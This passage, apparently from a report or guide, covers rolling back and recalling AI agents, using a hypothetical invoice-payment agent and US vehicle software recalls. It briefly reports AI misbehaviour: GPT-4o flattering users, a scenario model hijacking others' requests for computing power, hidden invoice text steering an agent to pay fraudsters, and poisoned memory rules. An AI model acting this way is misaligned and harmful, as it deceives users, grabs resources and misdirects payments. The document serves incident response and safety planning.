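For the invoice agent, one confirmed error could trigger a rollback, and three in 300 checks could trigger a suspension if no fallback exists. A payment above the €2,000 limit should trigger an immediate suspension, because it would mean the limit had failed. If staff found the same serious fault in versions 12 and 13, the company would have to consider shutting the agent down for all 400 customers.

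Some triggers have to work automatically because damage can happen faster than people can meet to decide on a response. O'Brien and colleagues cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of a software fault.

O'Brien and colleagues leave open who should have authority over the decisions left to people, but they describe one approach, Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any production-line worker trigger a pause. Amazon gave its customer support staff a similar power to pull a product after reports of defects. In one of the paper's scenarios, a model begins returning strange answers at night while the chief executive and head of security are asleep. The leader of the security team shuts the model down without asking them because the written plan allows it.

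Restarting a model should involve a slower procedure than stopping it. When AstraZeneca paused its COVID-19 vaccine trials after a participant fell ill, it needed approval from regulators in several countries to resume one of the trials. For a model that has shown it can cause a catastrophe, O'Brien and colleagues want an extremely high bar for redeployment, ideally with outside testers involved. An engineer at the invoice company who can suspend version 13 alone shouldn't be able to restore it alone, especially if that engineer wrote the repair.

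### What to agree beforehand, and why developers hesitate

A developer that withdraws a model may break its customers' products and lose those customers to a competitor. It may also face legal claims if its contracts don't let it restrict the service. O'Brien and colleagues add that a cautious developer can suffer these losses while less cautious rivals carry on, and that an open model may soon offer the same dangerous capability anyway. They expect developers to grow more hesitant to withdraw a model as more businesses build on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many customers could depend on either.

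Contracts can remove some of these reasons to wait. The invoice company's contract should let it restrict or roll back any version without notice, and should exclude emergency stops from its guarantee of continuous service. Otherwise, the company could restore a faulty version early to meet the guarantee. The contract should also say who pays for losses and require each customer to keep a fallback. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers could pool the cost of withdrawing models, as shipowners pool large losses through mutual insurance clubs.

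The company also needs the same rights over its suppliers. For example, a partner with its own copy of the model has to agree to stop using it when the developer asks.

In a Kiteworks survey of 459 security and compliance professionals, reported by ITPro, 79% said their organisations had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks sells security products, so it has an interest in reporting a high figure.

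### What OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* refers to an incident response plan and to teams that investigate incidents and, if necessary, "mitigate and contain" them. It does not list rollback or withdrawal as a step or give a threshold for either, although the internal plan may. If new evidence undermines OpenAI's reasons for accepting a model's risks, the framework commits the company to reassess them and update its published report on the model where EU law applies. When OpenAI (2026) published the framework on 28 May, it said its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to severe risks.

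In August, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. These steps keep unsafe models from reaching customers, which is easier than withdrawing them after release.

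Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally". Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, which is close to the coordination problem that O'Brien and colleagues described. The policy does include commitments that depend on competitors taking the same steps.

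An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a section called "Restrict Deployment and Further Scaling". The July edition has no section with that title, but Anthropic may have kept some commitments to restrict a model.

Neither company's policy would help much with version 13. Anthropic's policy covers catastrophic risks, and OpenAI's framework concentrates on severe harms such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. OpenAI's incident response plan is broader, but OpenAI doesn't promise business customers a rollback in its published description of the plan. If a new model snapshot started misreading invoices, the software company would have to rely on its contract or switch back to an older snapshot itself.

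### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

OpenAI had to choose between several of these responses when a GPT-4o update made ChatGPT flatter its users. It published a short account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April 2025 (VentureBeat, 2025) and a longer one on 2 May.

The warning signs before release were weak. The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of OpenAI's release checks tested for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update on the testers' impressions alone. It launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

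OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, after two days of monitoring use and feedback, it could see that the model wasn't behaving as expected. Late that night it changed the system prompt, a quick fix that it hoped would reduce much of the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems.

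OpenAI's two accounts give slightly different explanations. In the first, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In the second, which it described as an early assessment, it said that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have combined to cause the problem. One of these changes was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

OpenAI then said it would let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch, even when the numerical results looked good. It began adding tests for sycophancy and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it promised to explain even small updates in future.

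OpenAI was running GPT-4o as a chat model, so it had no misdirected payments to recover, although some users may have acted on bad advice. A 24-hour rollback would be more damaging for the invoice agent, because version 13 could send another 20 wrong payments in that time. The company could follow OpenAI's order and start with a quick restriction, such as holding every payment for approval, before rolling back.

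### When the earlier version is also unsafe

A rollback doesn't help if version 12 has the same fault. If the company is certain that version 13 is faulty, the expected cost of a rollback is $1,000 plus $20,000 times the chance that version 12 shares the fault. Suspension costs $10,000 either way, so it is cheaper when that chance exceeds 45%. Testing version 12 on the invoices that version 13 got wrong would help the company estimate that chance.

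Version 12 may also have a different fault, perhaps the one version 13 was meant to fix. For example, hidden text in an invoice might make version 12 pay a fraudster. A rollback would restore that weakness, and attackers might already have learned about it from the release notes for version 13. The company could return to version 12 and hold every payment for approval, or ask customers to pay their invoices by hand.

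O'Brien and colleagues recommend also withdrawing earlier versions when it is unclear whether rolling back would solve the problem. In their scenario about strange answers, the model has been hijacking other users' requests to gain computing power. The developer doesn't replace the hijacking model with an earlier one until it has checked whether the earlier one could do the same.

### The harm a sudden stop can do

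Suspending an agent can hurt people who have never heard of it. For example, suppliers may be paid late, and one may stop delivering. O'Brien and colleagues warn that shutting down a model could lead to deaths in some industries. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security tells ITPro that smaller companies are more exposed because they are likely to depend on the same few models. He advises businesses to list the processes that rely on AI and the provider behind each, and to prepare fallbacks for the most important processes.

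The obvious fallback for the invoice agent is a clerk. Version 13 makes 2,000 payments a day. At five minutes each, these would take clerks 167 hours, or a day's work for about 21 people. That is an average of just over four hours for each of the 40 customers, and many could manage this for a day or two if they still had staff who knew how to do the work.

O'Brien and colleagues also suggest keeping the service running for customers who can't safely lose it, such as emergency services, and contacting them first. Such exemptions can leave the danger in place. In one scenario, the exempt customers keep receiving the faulty answers. In another, the developer allows no exemptions because attackers could take over the exempt accounts.

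An exemption for the invoice agent would need its own safeguard. A hospital that has to pay for medicines today could keep using version 13 if a clerk compared both account numbers before each payment was sent. At one minute each, checking an average day's 50 payments would take 50 minutes.

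## Carry out the recall and repair what the version did

Suppose the checkers are unlucky and find version 13's first wrong payment only at the end of its third day. The company decides to return the 40 customers to version 12 and needs another 12 hours to do it. By then, version 13 has sent about 70 payments to the wrong accounts, and the company knows of one or two. The company has to remove version 13 everywhere it is in use, then find the wrong payments and put right what it can.

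### The steps for a hosted agent

| Step | How it can fail | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Block new sessions | A forgotten scheduler keeps starting version 13 | New run numbers appear with the hash 91fe |
| 2. Stop current tasks at a safe point | A task stops between sending a payment and recording the reply | The log has payments without a bank reply |
| 3. Revoke credentials | The bank accepts an old login until it expires | A test request with the old login succeeds |
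| 4. Cancel queued jobs and sub-agents | Scheduled payments remain in another system | Payments go out after the last agent has stopped |
| 5. Switch to the fallback | Version 12 repeats or skips work that version 13 began | Suppliers receive two payments, or none |
| 6. Reach cloud resellers | A reseller keeps running its own copy | The reseller's usage reports still list version 13 |
| 7. Preserve logs and weights | Routine deletion removes the evidence | Investigators ask for a file that no longer exists |
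| 8. Confirm that nothing still runs | The list of copies is incomplete | The bank receives another payment from version 13 |

Staff block new sessions first so that the scheduler doesn't start more tasks while they are stopping the existing ones. A payment can be stopped safely either before the agent calls the bank or after it has recorded the bank's reply. If each payment takes three minutes, about four are in progress at any moment, so letting them finish has little downside. If an agent is deleting files or attacking another system, staff should revoke its access and stop it at once, and sort out the half-finished work later.

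When a task stops halfway, an error message doesn't prove the payment failed. The bank may have sent the money and lost the connection before replying. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) makes this point about remote services in general. Staff should ask the bank whether the payment went through before anyone sends it again.

Revoking credentials blocks any copy still running after the first two steps, but some logins keep working after revocation until they expire. If the bank's logins last an hour, the 40 copies could make another 83 payments in that time. The company should ask the bank to reject the old logins immediately, then try one to confirm that it no longer works.

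Work that an agent has queued can still run after the agent is stopped. If version 13 has already scheduled 300 payments for Friday, the bank will still send them, and about three will go to the wrong account. Staff should save the list of payments before cancelling them, because version 12 will have to schedule them again. They also need to trace any sub-agents through the delegation records. A user of the programming agent Kilo Code found that its "revert" command undid the main agent's edits but not those of its sub-agents (Hapuarachchi, 2026, *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*).

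The invoice company hosts every copy itself, but many developers also sell through cloud resellers. If a reseller ran its own copy of version 13 for five of the 40 customers, that copy would keep making 250 payments a day, two or three of them wrong, until the reseller stopped it. The company would need a contact at the reseller who answers at night, and a written confirmation that gives the version's hash and the time of its last run.

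Copying the evidence comes late in the list because it can take hours. But the company should switch off automatic deletion at the start of the recall and copy each agent's memory before version 12 writes to it. It can't copy the rented model's weights, so it should ask the model's developer to keep that snapshot available for tests.

To confirm that no copy is still running, the company needs evidence from outside its own list of copies, such as the bank's entries or the model developer's record of requests. OpenAI found another variant of its research model six days after staff had reported shutting the family down. A single missed copy of version 13 would make about two payments an hour. If payments arrive at random, the chance of seeing none is 12% in the first hour and 0.2% over three hours. A copy working for a customer that pays its invoices once a month could go much longer without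 a payment, so somebody should also check each customer's copy directly.

### Why the old version may not behave as it did

Version 12 will work as it did last week only if its stored memory, databases and outside tools are also as they were.

For example, DigitalOcean, a cloud company that hosts agents, says in its documentation that a customer can roll back to an earlier version only if that version's knowledge bases (the document collections it searches), guardrails and routes to functions and other agents are still available. Agents deployed with DigitalOcean's development kit have no automatic rollback, so their owners have to redeploy the old code themselves.

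Another platform, Omnidim, restores the old configuration even if some knowledge files or integrations have been deleted, and lists those as skipped, according to its *Agent version history*. This gets customers working sooner, but somebody has to read the list. If the connection to the supplier database were on it, version 12 would restart without the account numbers it needs.

A company can find these problems before an emergency. According to the documentation for Pulumi, a tool for managing cloud services, DigitalOcean's record of each version includes a field that indicates whether the company can roll back to it. Checking that field every night would alert the company if it lost its fallback.

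DigitalOcean also gives a redeployed agent a new hash. After a rollback, a company that relied on the platform's hashes would see an unfamiliar version in its payment records and have to note that it was version 12. The manifest hash avoids this problem because a correctly restored version 12 still reports c20b. But the hash can still match after a change on someone else's server, so the company should also run test invoices through version 12 before customers rely on it.

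Memory is harder to restore. If version 13 stored a rule that payments to certain suppliers need no check, version 12 would read and follow it after the rollback. The company could restore the memory from before version 13, but each copy would then also lose 3.5 days of useful notes.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested a similar choice with files that an agent had edited and someone else had then changed. Restoring the saved original removed the agent's edit but also erased the other person's work. A merge kept that work when it was in a separate paragraph from the agent's edit, and left overlapping changes for a person to settle. The test files were small and artificial, but the same approach would suit the agent's memory. The company could use the lineage records to remove the notes that version 13 wrote by mistake and keep the rest.

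Few public reports of people using agent recovery features describe a full recovery. Hapuarachchi collected 128 reports from real work, covering 38 coding agents and other agent systems. Of these, 19 described a full recovery, 54 a partial one and 45 a failure, while ten were unclear. Rollback fully succeeded in one of 15 reports, and resuming from a saved checkpoint in one of 27. Some sessions resumed without their settings.

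The counts can't give a failure rate, because people mostly report problems when something breaks, and 98 of the 128 reports rested solely on issues filed on GitHub, a site for sharing code. AI agents also did the first round of categorizing the reports, although Hapuarachchi checked every final label. Logs had the best results, with seven full recoveries and no outright failures in 25 reports, because they let people work out what had happened and repair it by hand. That is another reason to preserve them before trying a rollback.

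### Copies outside the developer's control

If the invoice company had built version 13 on an open-weight model and published the whole agent, the eight steps would reach only the copies on its own computers.

An open model can quickly gain many descendants, which are models that other people make from it. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One version of IBM's Granite model had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. Some were fine-tuned (trained further), and others were compressed to run on smaller computers. Only 18 came directly from IBM's model, so a warning sent just to their makers would have missed the other 128.

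Most models are also built from a small number of base models. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) traced 98,436 models, about 90% of those it analysed, to 161 base models. One chain of descent was 40 models deep. A fault in a popular base model could therefore affect thousands of models derived from it, although further training might remove it from some.

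These family trees depend on people recording which model they started from. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) identifies undocumented base models and scattered registries as the main barriers to tracing descent, for both publishers and users of models. When the recorded link is missing, the model's description may still help. In *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026), a simple search for model names in the descriptions found the right parent in 54.3% of 2,055 test cases. A developer relying on that search alone would miss almost half the links, and one missed link can hide a whole branch of the tree.

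Once a developer knows which copies exist, it can ask Hugging Face or another repository to remove them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes removal as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, because it makes copies harder to find. Removal doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found that others had repackaged each modified model in its sample 2.4 times on average, so removing one repository can leave copies in other accounts, formats and registries.

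A notice can reach people who already have a copy, but they have to see it and act on it. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) examined 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a public security database had flagged, for example because loading the model could run hidden code. Of these, 3,757 (22.1%) appeared in the code of at least one public project. The flagged models also had 419 fine-tuned descendants and appeared in more than 1,200 deployed applications. One text classifier had more than 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 code repositories.

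These figures show that flagged models remain in circulation, but not how many people ignored a warning. Some of the code may be older than the warning, and some of the projects may no longer run. Nguyen and colleagues found that none of the common ways of using the models in code included a check on where the model came from. A public list of faulty models would do more good if the software that loads a model checked the list automatically.

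Even car makers, which can look up registered owners, don't get every recalled car repaired. The publisher of an open model usually has no such register. It could ask people for a contact address before they download the model, but it still wouldn't know who got copies from those people.

A licence can require users to stop using a recalled version and to pass on the recall notice. That gives the developer a claim against an identifiable business, but is little help against an anonymous user. A recall clause could also easily be lost when others build on the model, as other licence terms have been. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, checked models labelled with common permissive licences, which let people reuse and alter them freely. Only 3.2% included both the full licence text and a copyright notice. Of the applications built on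 models that had both, only 5.75% kept the copyright notice. Laufer and colleagues also found descendants with more permissive licences than their parents, sometimes contrary to the parent's terms.

A developer has more control over a copy on a customer's phone or laptop if the software checks for updates. The developer can send a replacement, or design the agent to stop unless it receives a new permit every few days. But a device that is offline won't receive the update, and if the permit system fails, copies that don't need recalling will stop too. An update can also prevent a device from receiving later fixes. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike left many computers unable to start, so they couldn't download the fix.

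If a copy is stolen, the developer can't count on any cooperation. The developer can replace every password and key the copy contained, ask hosting companies to remove the copy, and warn the services it might contact. With these steps, the invoice company could stop a stolen version 13 from using its customers' bank accounts, but not from running.

### What can be undone

After stopping a version, the company has to deal with the effects of what it did. *Revisable by Design* (2026) defines categories for sorting the version's actions. A reversible action has an exact inverse, which puts everything back as it was. A compensable action has no exact inverse, but a further action can produce an acceptable result. An irreversible action has no such remedy, or the remedy would cost too much.

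| What version 13 did | Kind | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Saved a false note in its memory | Reversible, if nothing has used it | Delete the note |
| Scheduled a payment that the bank hasn't sent | Reversible | Cancel the payment |
| Sent €1,840 to the wrong account | Compensable, if the account's owner cooperates | Recover the money and pay the supplier |
| Showed the customer's name to that owner | Irreversible | Tell the customer |

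A payment can change category over time. It is reversible while it waits at the bank, compensable while the money is in the wrong account, and perhaps irreversible once the account's owner has spent it. *Task-State Governance* (2026) treats a completed financial settlement as irreversible. That is a sensible assumption before an agent pays, but it is still worth asking for the money back afterwards.

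Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring something exactly. There must be a full record of its earlier state, whoever restores it must be able to do so without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. A completed payment fails the second condition because the payer can't take money out of the recipient's account, and the third because the recipient has seen the deposit.

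They also sorted 536 tools that agents can use into five classes, with 333 in the lowest, which covers tools that only read information, and 115 in the highest, which covers actions such as sending content to outsiders. These ratings are drafts, and when Sufi reviewed a sample of 148 tools with help from an AI model, his ratings matched the draft for only 75. A company should therefore assess for itself what each of its agent's tools can do before the agent starts work.

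*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* points out that compensation is a separate operation, with its own permissions and failures, and that it might not reverse every consequence. The invoice agent may have permission to send money but not to request a refund. Even if the refund arrives, the supplier may have charged a late fee or stopped a delivery.

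The wrong payment may also have affected other systems. Suppose version 13 marked the paper supplier's invoice as paid. Because of that entry, a second agent might tell the supplier that the money is on its way, and a third might leave the invoice out of next week's cash forecast. Correcting the entry won't withdraw the message or update the forecast, so staff have to follow the records from the payment to everything that used it. *Always-On Agents* explains that the system has to record these links when the agent acts, because a later rollback can't work without them.

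It is harder to show that a repair is complete than to show that something went wrong. According to the survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, one successful attempt proves that an attack on an agent's memory works, but a recovery has to cover every place where the false information might become active again. The survey found little evidence on repairing items derived from the false information, or on testing agents after they resume learning. After deleting version 13's false rule, the company should therefore give each copy an invoice that would have triggered the rule, and repeat the test a few weeks later.

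The company should also notify the people affected. Each of the 40 customers made about 175 payments through version 13, so at a 1% error rate about 33 of them would have at least one wrong payment. Their notices should list those payments and say what the company has already done and what the customer still has to do. The company should also contact the other customers, who will otherwise wonder whether their payments are safe. Suppliers need to know when their money will arrive, and anyone running an agent that used the false entries needs to know which entries to discard.

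### Research systems that undo agents' actions

Several research systems are designed to automate these repairs. Most draw on database transactions, which group several changes together and cancel all of them if one fails.

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, give the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. Atomix lets the agent make the bookings immediately because it can cancel them later, perhaps for a fee. It holds the email until the whole job is ready to be finalized, and does the same with money transfers. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other bookings in reverse order and discards the email.

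The researchers tested Atomix on customer service tasks for a simulated shop, with a 30% chance of a fault in each tool call. Atomix completed 57% of 30 tasks without leaving stray or duplicate effects, while most of the alternatives completed between 0% and 7%. But one simpler method, which returns to a saved checkpoint and replays the work, reached 53%, a difference of one task. Atomix did better at controlling irreversible actions. In a separate test, it blocked all 500 invalid emails and released all 500 valid ones.

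Those results depend on somebody having classified every tool correctly. Atomix also doesn't check whether an action makes sense, so it would have released version 13's payments, which completed without any technical fault. A company can add its own check before an action becomes final, and comparing account numbers at that point would have caught the wrong payments. Holding every payment for a day would also have helped, because about 20 of the 70 wrong payments would still have been waiting when the company stopped version 13. However, every supplier would have received its money a day later.

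Undoing changes inside a computer can be fast. *Cordon* (2026) stages an agent's changes and discards them if the task fails. In 15 trials with scripted failures, the median rollback took 4.17 milliseconds. Rollback took up 2.9% of the measured time, and most of the rest was spent running the failed step and checking that work could continue. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores an agent's context and working environment together, and keeps information from the failed attempt for the next one.

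Repairing effects on outside systems requires choosing a compensating action. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) reports that SagaLLM uses a language model to find the right action and its inputs, and warns that the model may make them up. For the invoice agent, an invented account number in a refund request could send a second payment to the wrong account. *POLAR* (2026) works out a recovery sequence before the agent acts, so a person can inspect the sequence before approving the action.

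None of this appears to have reached ordinary use. Hapuarachchi, who helped to develop Robust Agent Compensation, examined 12 research systems and found no public report of anyone relying on their recovery guarantees in real work. None of the 38 systems in practical use offered a way to compensate for an agent's outside effects. Two could remove their own partial changes when a later step failed, but nothing else. The invoice company will therefore have to recover its payments through the bank and by telephone.

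### Reviewing the payments

The agent made 70,000 payments for all 400 customers in 3.5 days. The version records narrow the review to the 7,000 that version 13 made, about 70 of which are wrong. At one minute per payment, checking the 7,000 by hand takes 117 hours, compared with 1,167 hours for all 70,000.

The full provenance records make the review faster still. Each one contains the account number the agent read in the supplier database and the one it sent to the bank, so a short program can list every payment where they differ. If the records held only the version, staff would have to compare each payment with today's database, and a correct payment to a supplier that had changed banks since Tuesday would look like an error. Staff should also compare the list with the bank statements, in case a record is missing or false.

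They should start with the most recent payments, because the bank may still be able to stop them. Suppose it stops five, the owners of the wrong accounts return 57, and eight are lost. The suppliers shouldn't have to wait for refunds, so each customer should send the payment again, to the right account, as soon as staff confirm the error. Somebody has to decide whether version 12 or a clerk will do this. Otherwise both might, and the supplier would be paid twice.

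### Before the version returns to service

A recalled system can return to service, as Anthropic's Fable 5 did after its shutdown in June 2026. Version 13 should return unchanged only if the investigation shows that the fault lay elsewhere. If the engineers change its prompt or tools, the result is a new version, version 14.

The company should first be able to explain and reproduce the fault. The review has produced a good test, because staff now know the correct account for all 7,000 payments. Engineers can run version 13 on the same invoices with the payment tool disconnected. The test can detect the fault if version 13 makes about 70 errors again. If it makes none, the test is missing whatever caused them, and a clean result for version 14 would be very little evidence that the fault is fixed.

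If version 14 then makes no errors in 7,000 payments, the company can be 95% confident that version 14's error rate on invoices like these is below about one in 2,300. At 20,000 payments a day, that still allows up to nine wrong payments a day. The engineers may also have fitted the repair to these invoices, so version 14 should also pass a test on invoices they haven't seen.

The company also needs to show that no copy of version 13 is still running and that it has removed the version's false notes from memory. It should rehearse another return to version 12, including the memory and tools, in case the repair fails. A second person should then review this evidence and approve the release.

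Version 14 should go to a few customers first, including some whose payments went wrong under version 13, and staff should check a larger share of its payments than usual.

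## Learn from recalls of cars, aircraft, medical devices and food

The software company has to invent its own procedure for recalling version 13. Makers of cars, aircraft, medical devices and food already follow rules that specify which findings require action, who must act and how fast. Cars are the closest comparison because manufacturers now carry out some recalls entirely through software updates.

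### How a vehicle recall works in the United States

A carmaker that decides one of its products has a safety defect must tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, within five working days. It must then notify owners, normally within 60 days, repair the defect for free and report every quarter on how many vehicles it has repaired. NHTSA can investigate and order a recall, but manufacturers start most recalls themselves.

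The five working days start when the company decides on a recall, not when the first accident happens. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, decided on Friday 24 April 2026 to recall software that could drive into flooded roads. NHTSA dates Waymo's report 1 May, the fifth working day after that decision. A company can take much longer to decide. Waymo finished updating software that had driven into gates and chains on 26 December 2024, according to CBS News, but NHTSA dates the recall report 12 May 2025, more than four months later.

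A carmaker that fixes a safety defect remotely must still report it. InsideEVs quotes NHTSA as requiring a recall notice for any over-the-air update that mitigates a defect posing an unreasonable safety risk. Waymo (2024) explained that its first recall notice was meant to inform the public of an update it had begun installing in December 2023. Its taxis kept running throughout. Under a similar rule for agents, the invoice company would have to publish a report on version 13 even if it had returned all 40 customers to version 12 overnight.

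### Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta 10.3

In 2021 Tesla was trying out a driver-assistance program, Full Self-Driving Beta, with a limited group of customers. Late on Saturday 23 October it sent them version 10.3, as part of firmware release 2021.36.5.2. The update could break the communication between two chips when a car woke from a low-power mode. The car might then misjudge how other vehicles were moving, sound false collision warnings and brake for no reason. Tesla described its response in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021):

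1. On Sunday morning customers began reporting the fault. Within hours Tesla cancelled the update on cars that had not installed it. On the others it switched off collision warnings and automatic braking, went back to the nearest available version, or did both.
2. By Sunday evening engineers had reproduced the fault, found its cause and written a correction, 2021.36.5.3, which they tested overnight.
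3. On Monday Tesla began sending out the correction and turned the safety features back on in cars that had installed it.
4. On Tuesday Tesla decided that this was a recall. When it filed the report on Friday, all but 17 of the 11,704 cars had the correction, or more than 99.8%.

Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries. The quick restriction made cars less safe in a real emergency because it turned off automatic braking, but it lasted only a day or so for most owners.

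Tesla identified the affected cars from its records of firmware releases. It could not have defined this recall by factory or year, as carmakers do for a bad batch of brakes, because it had built the cars between July 2017 and October 2021 and their serial numbers were not sequential. The firmware version served as the identifier in place of a serial number, much as the manifest hash would for an agent.

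An unofficial copy of NHTSA's data, *Unexpected activation of automatic emergency brake*, gives a later count of 11,728 cars and a completion rate of 100%. Recalls that need a garage visit have lower completion rates. In the mid-2010s, NHTSA estimated that owners left about a quarter of recalled vehicles unrepaired.

### The robotaxi recalls

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, named exact software versions in NHTSA's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023). It had updated every affected car before it filed, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029*. Waymo usually gives a release date instead, as in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013*, on its first recall, and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, on the gates and chains. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), on a fault that could make its cars hit poles, Waymo had to specify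 the map as well as the software. An agent's manifest lists data sources and settings alongside the model for the same reason.

Cruise issued a recall in November 2023 after one of its cars hit a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October and then tried to pull over instead of staying where it was. The fault was in the collision detection subsystem, which NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) lists as the recalled equipment. Autonomous Vehicle International reported that Cruise updated its supervised test cars first and promised to update the driverless ones before they returned to service. California had already revoked Cruise's driverless permits.

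| Recall | Fault | Affected software | Vehicles | Time to remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, October 2021 | Braked for no reason | Firmware 2021.36.5.2 | 11,704 | Over 99.8% within six days of release |
| Cruise, April 2023 | Misjudged articulated vehicles | All Delta/2023.01.12.00; Delta/2023.02.09.00 before build 08.00 | 300 | All updated nine days before the report |
| Cruise, November 2023 | Moved after a crash | Collision detection subsystem | 950 | Test cars within 36 days of the accident; driverless cars later |
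| Waymo, February 2024 | Misjudged a towed truck | Before the release of 20 December 2023 | 444 | Within two months of the first collision |
| Waymo, June 2024 | Could hit poles | Before the release of 29 May and the map of 4 June 2024 | 672 | All updated four days before the report |
| Waymo, May 2025 | Hit gates and chains | Before the release of 7 November 2024 | 1,212 | All updated 137 days before the report |
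| Waymo, December 2025 | Passed stopped school buses | From the release of 20 August 2025 until that of 5 November | 3,067 | 56 days after the first known event |
| Waymo, May 2026 | Entered flooded roads | Fifth and sixth generation, before changes on 20 April | 3,791 | Limits the same day; final remedy still to come when Waymo reported |
| Waymo, June 2026 | Entered freeway construction zones | Fifth generation, where capable of driverless freeway trips | 3,871 | 79 days after the first event |
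| Waymo, November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes | Fifth and sixth generation | 4,488 | No remedy yet; freeway trips stopped |
| Waymo, November 2026 | Moved off after an officer's signal to stop | Fifth and sixth generation | 4,488 | 182 days after the collision |

Insurance Journal (2024) gives the size of Waymo's first recall and the month Waymo updated the cars, and NHTSA gives the date Waymo finished the pole repair.

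Waymo owns its cars, so it can find every one without contacting anyone else. The invoice company can do the same with its hosted copies. Even so, most of these remedies took weeks or months, because the companies first had to recognise a pattern, find its cause and test a repair. Cruise's hard-braking recall took longer. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* dates the start of the government's investigation to December 2022, and Cruise filed the *Equipment Recall Report* (2024), covering 1,194 vehicles, in August 2024.

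A company can restrict a car's use much faster than it can fix the car. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo slowed down but still drove into floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit. The same day, Waymo changed its maps and weather rules for the whole fleet to keep cars away from fast roads that might flood, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). NHTSA treats these changes as an interim remedy. Waymo began updating its cars' response to hand signals only in mid-September, four months after a collision on 8 May, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*.

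### Fixes that reached every car

Waymo's school-bus fault arose when a new release interacted with an old feature meant to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software could classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and make the car drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) dates the first known event to 22 September. Waymo's monitoring detected it, but engineers identified the behaviour only in October, while investigating a rise in such incidents. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

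By 17 November 2025 every affected car had the new software. A year later NHTSA opened a "recall query" covering 2,895 vehicles to review whether the remedy had worked. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo completed the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Another federal agency, the NTSB, is investigating incidents from January 2026 in Austin, Texas.

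The timing alone doesn't prove that the update failed, because the faulty release was in wide use for about two months and about a year has passed since. If cars had illegally passed 12 buses in those two months and 20 in the following twelve, most of the incidents would have come after the fix, even though the monthly rate had dropped by 72%. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, but the January incidents happened after every car in the fleet had the update. The invoice company should likewise report both the share of copies running version 14 and the rate of wrong payments since.

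In April 2026, Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times, and the company restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, updated the fleet between 16 and 29 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports from the recall documents that there were eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November.

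California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, citing "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective action (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped freeway trips in other states. On 19 November it filed a recall but had no permanent remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

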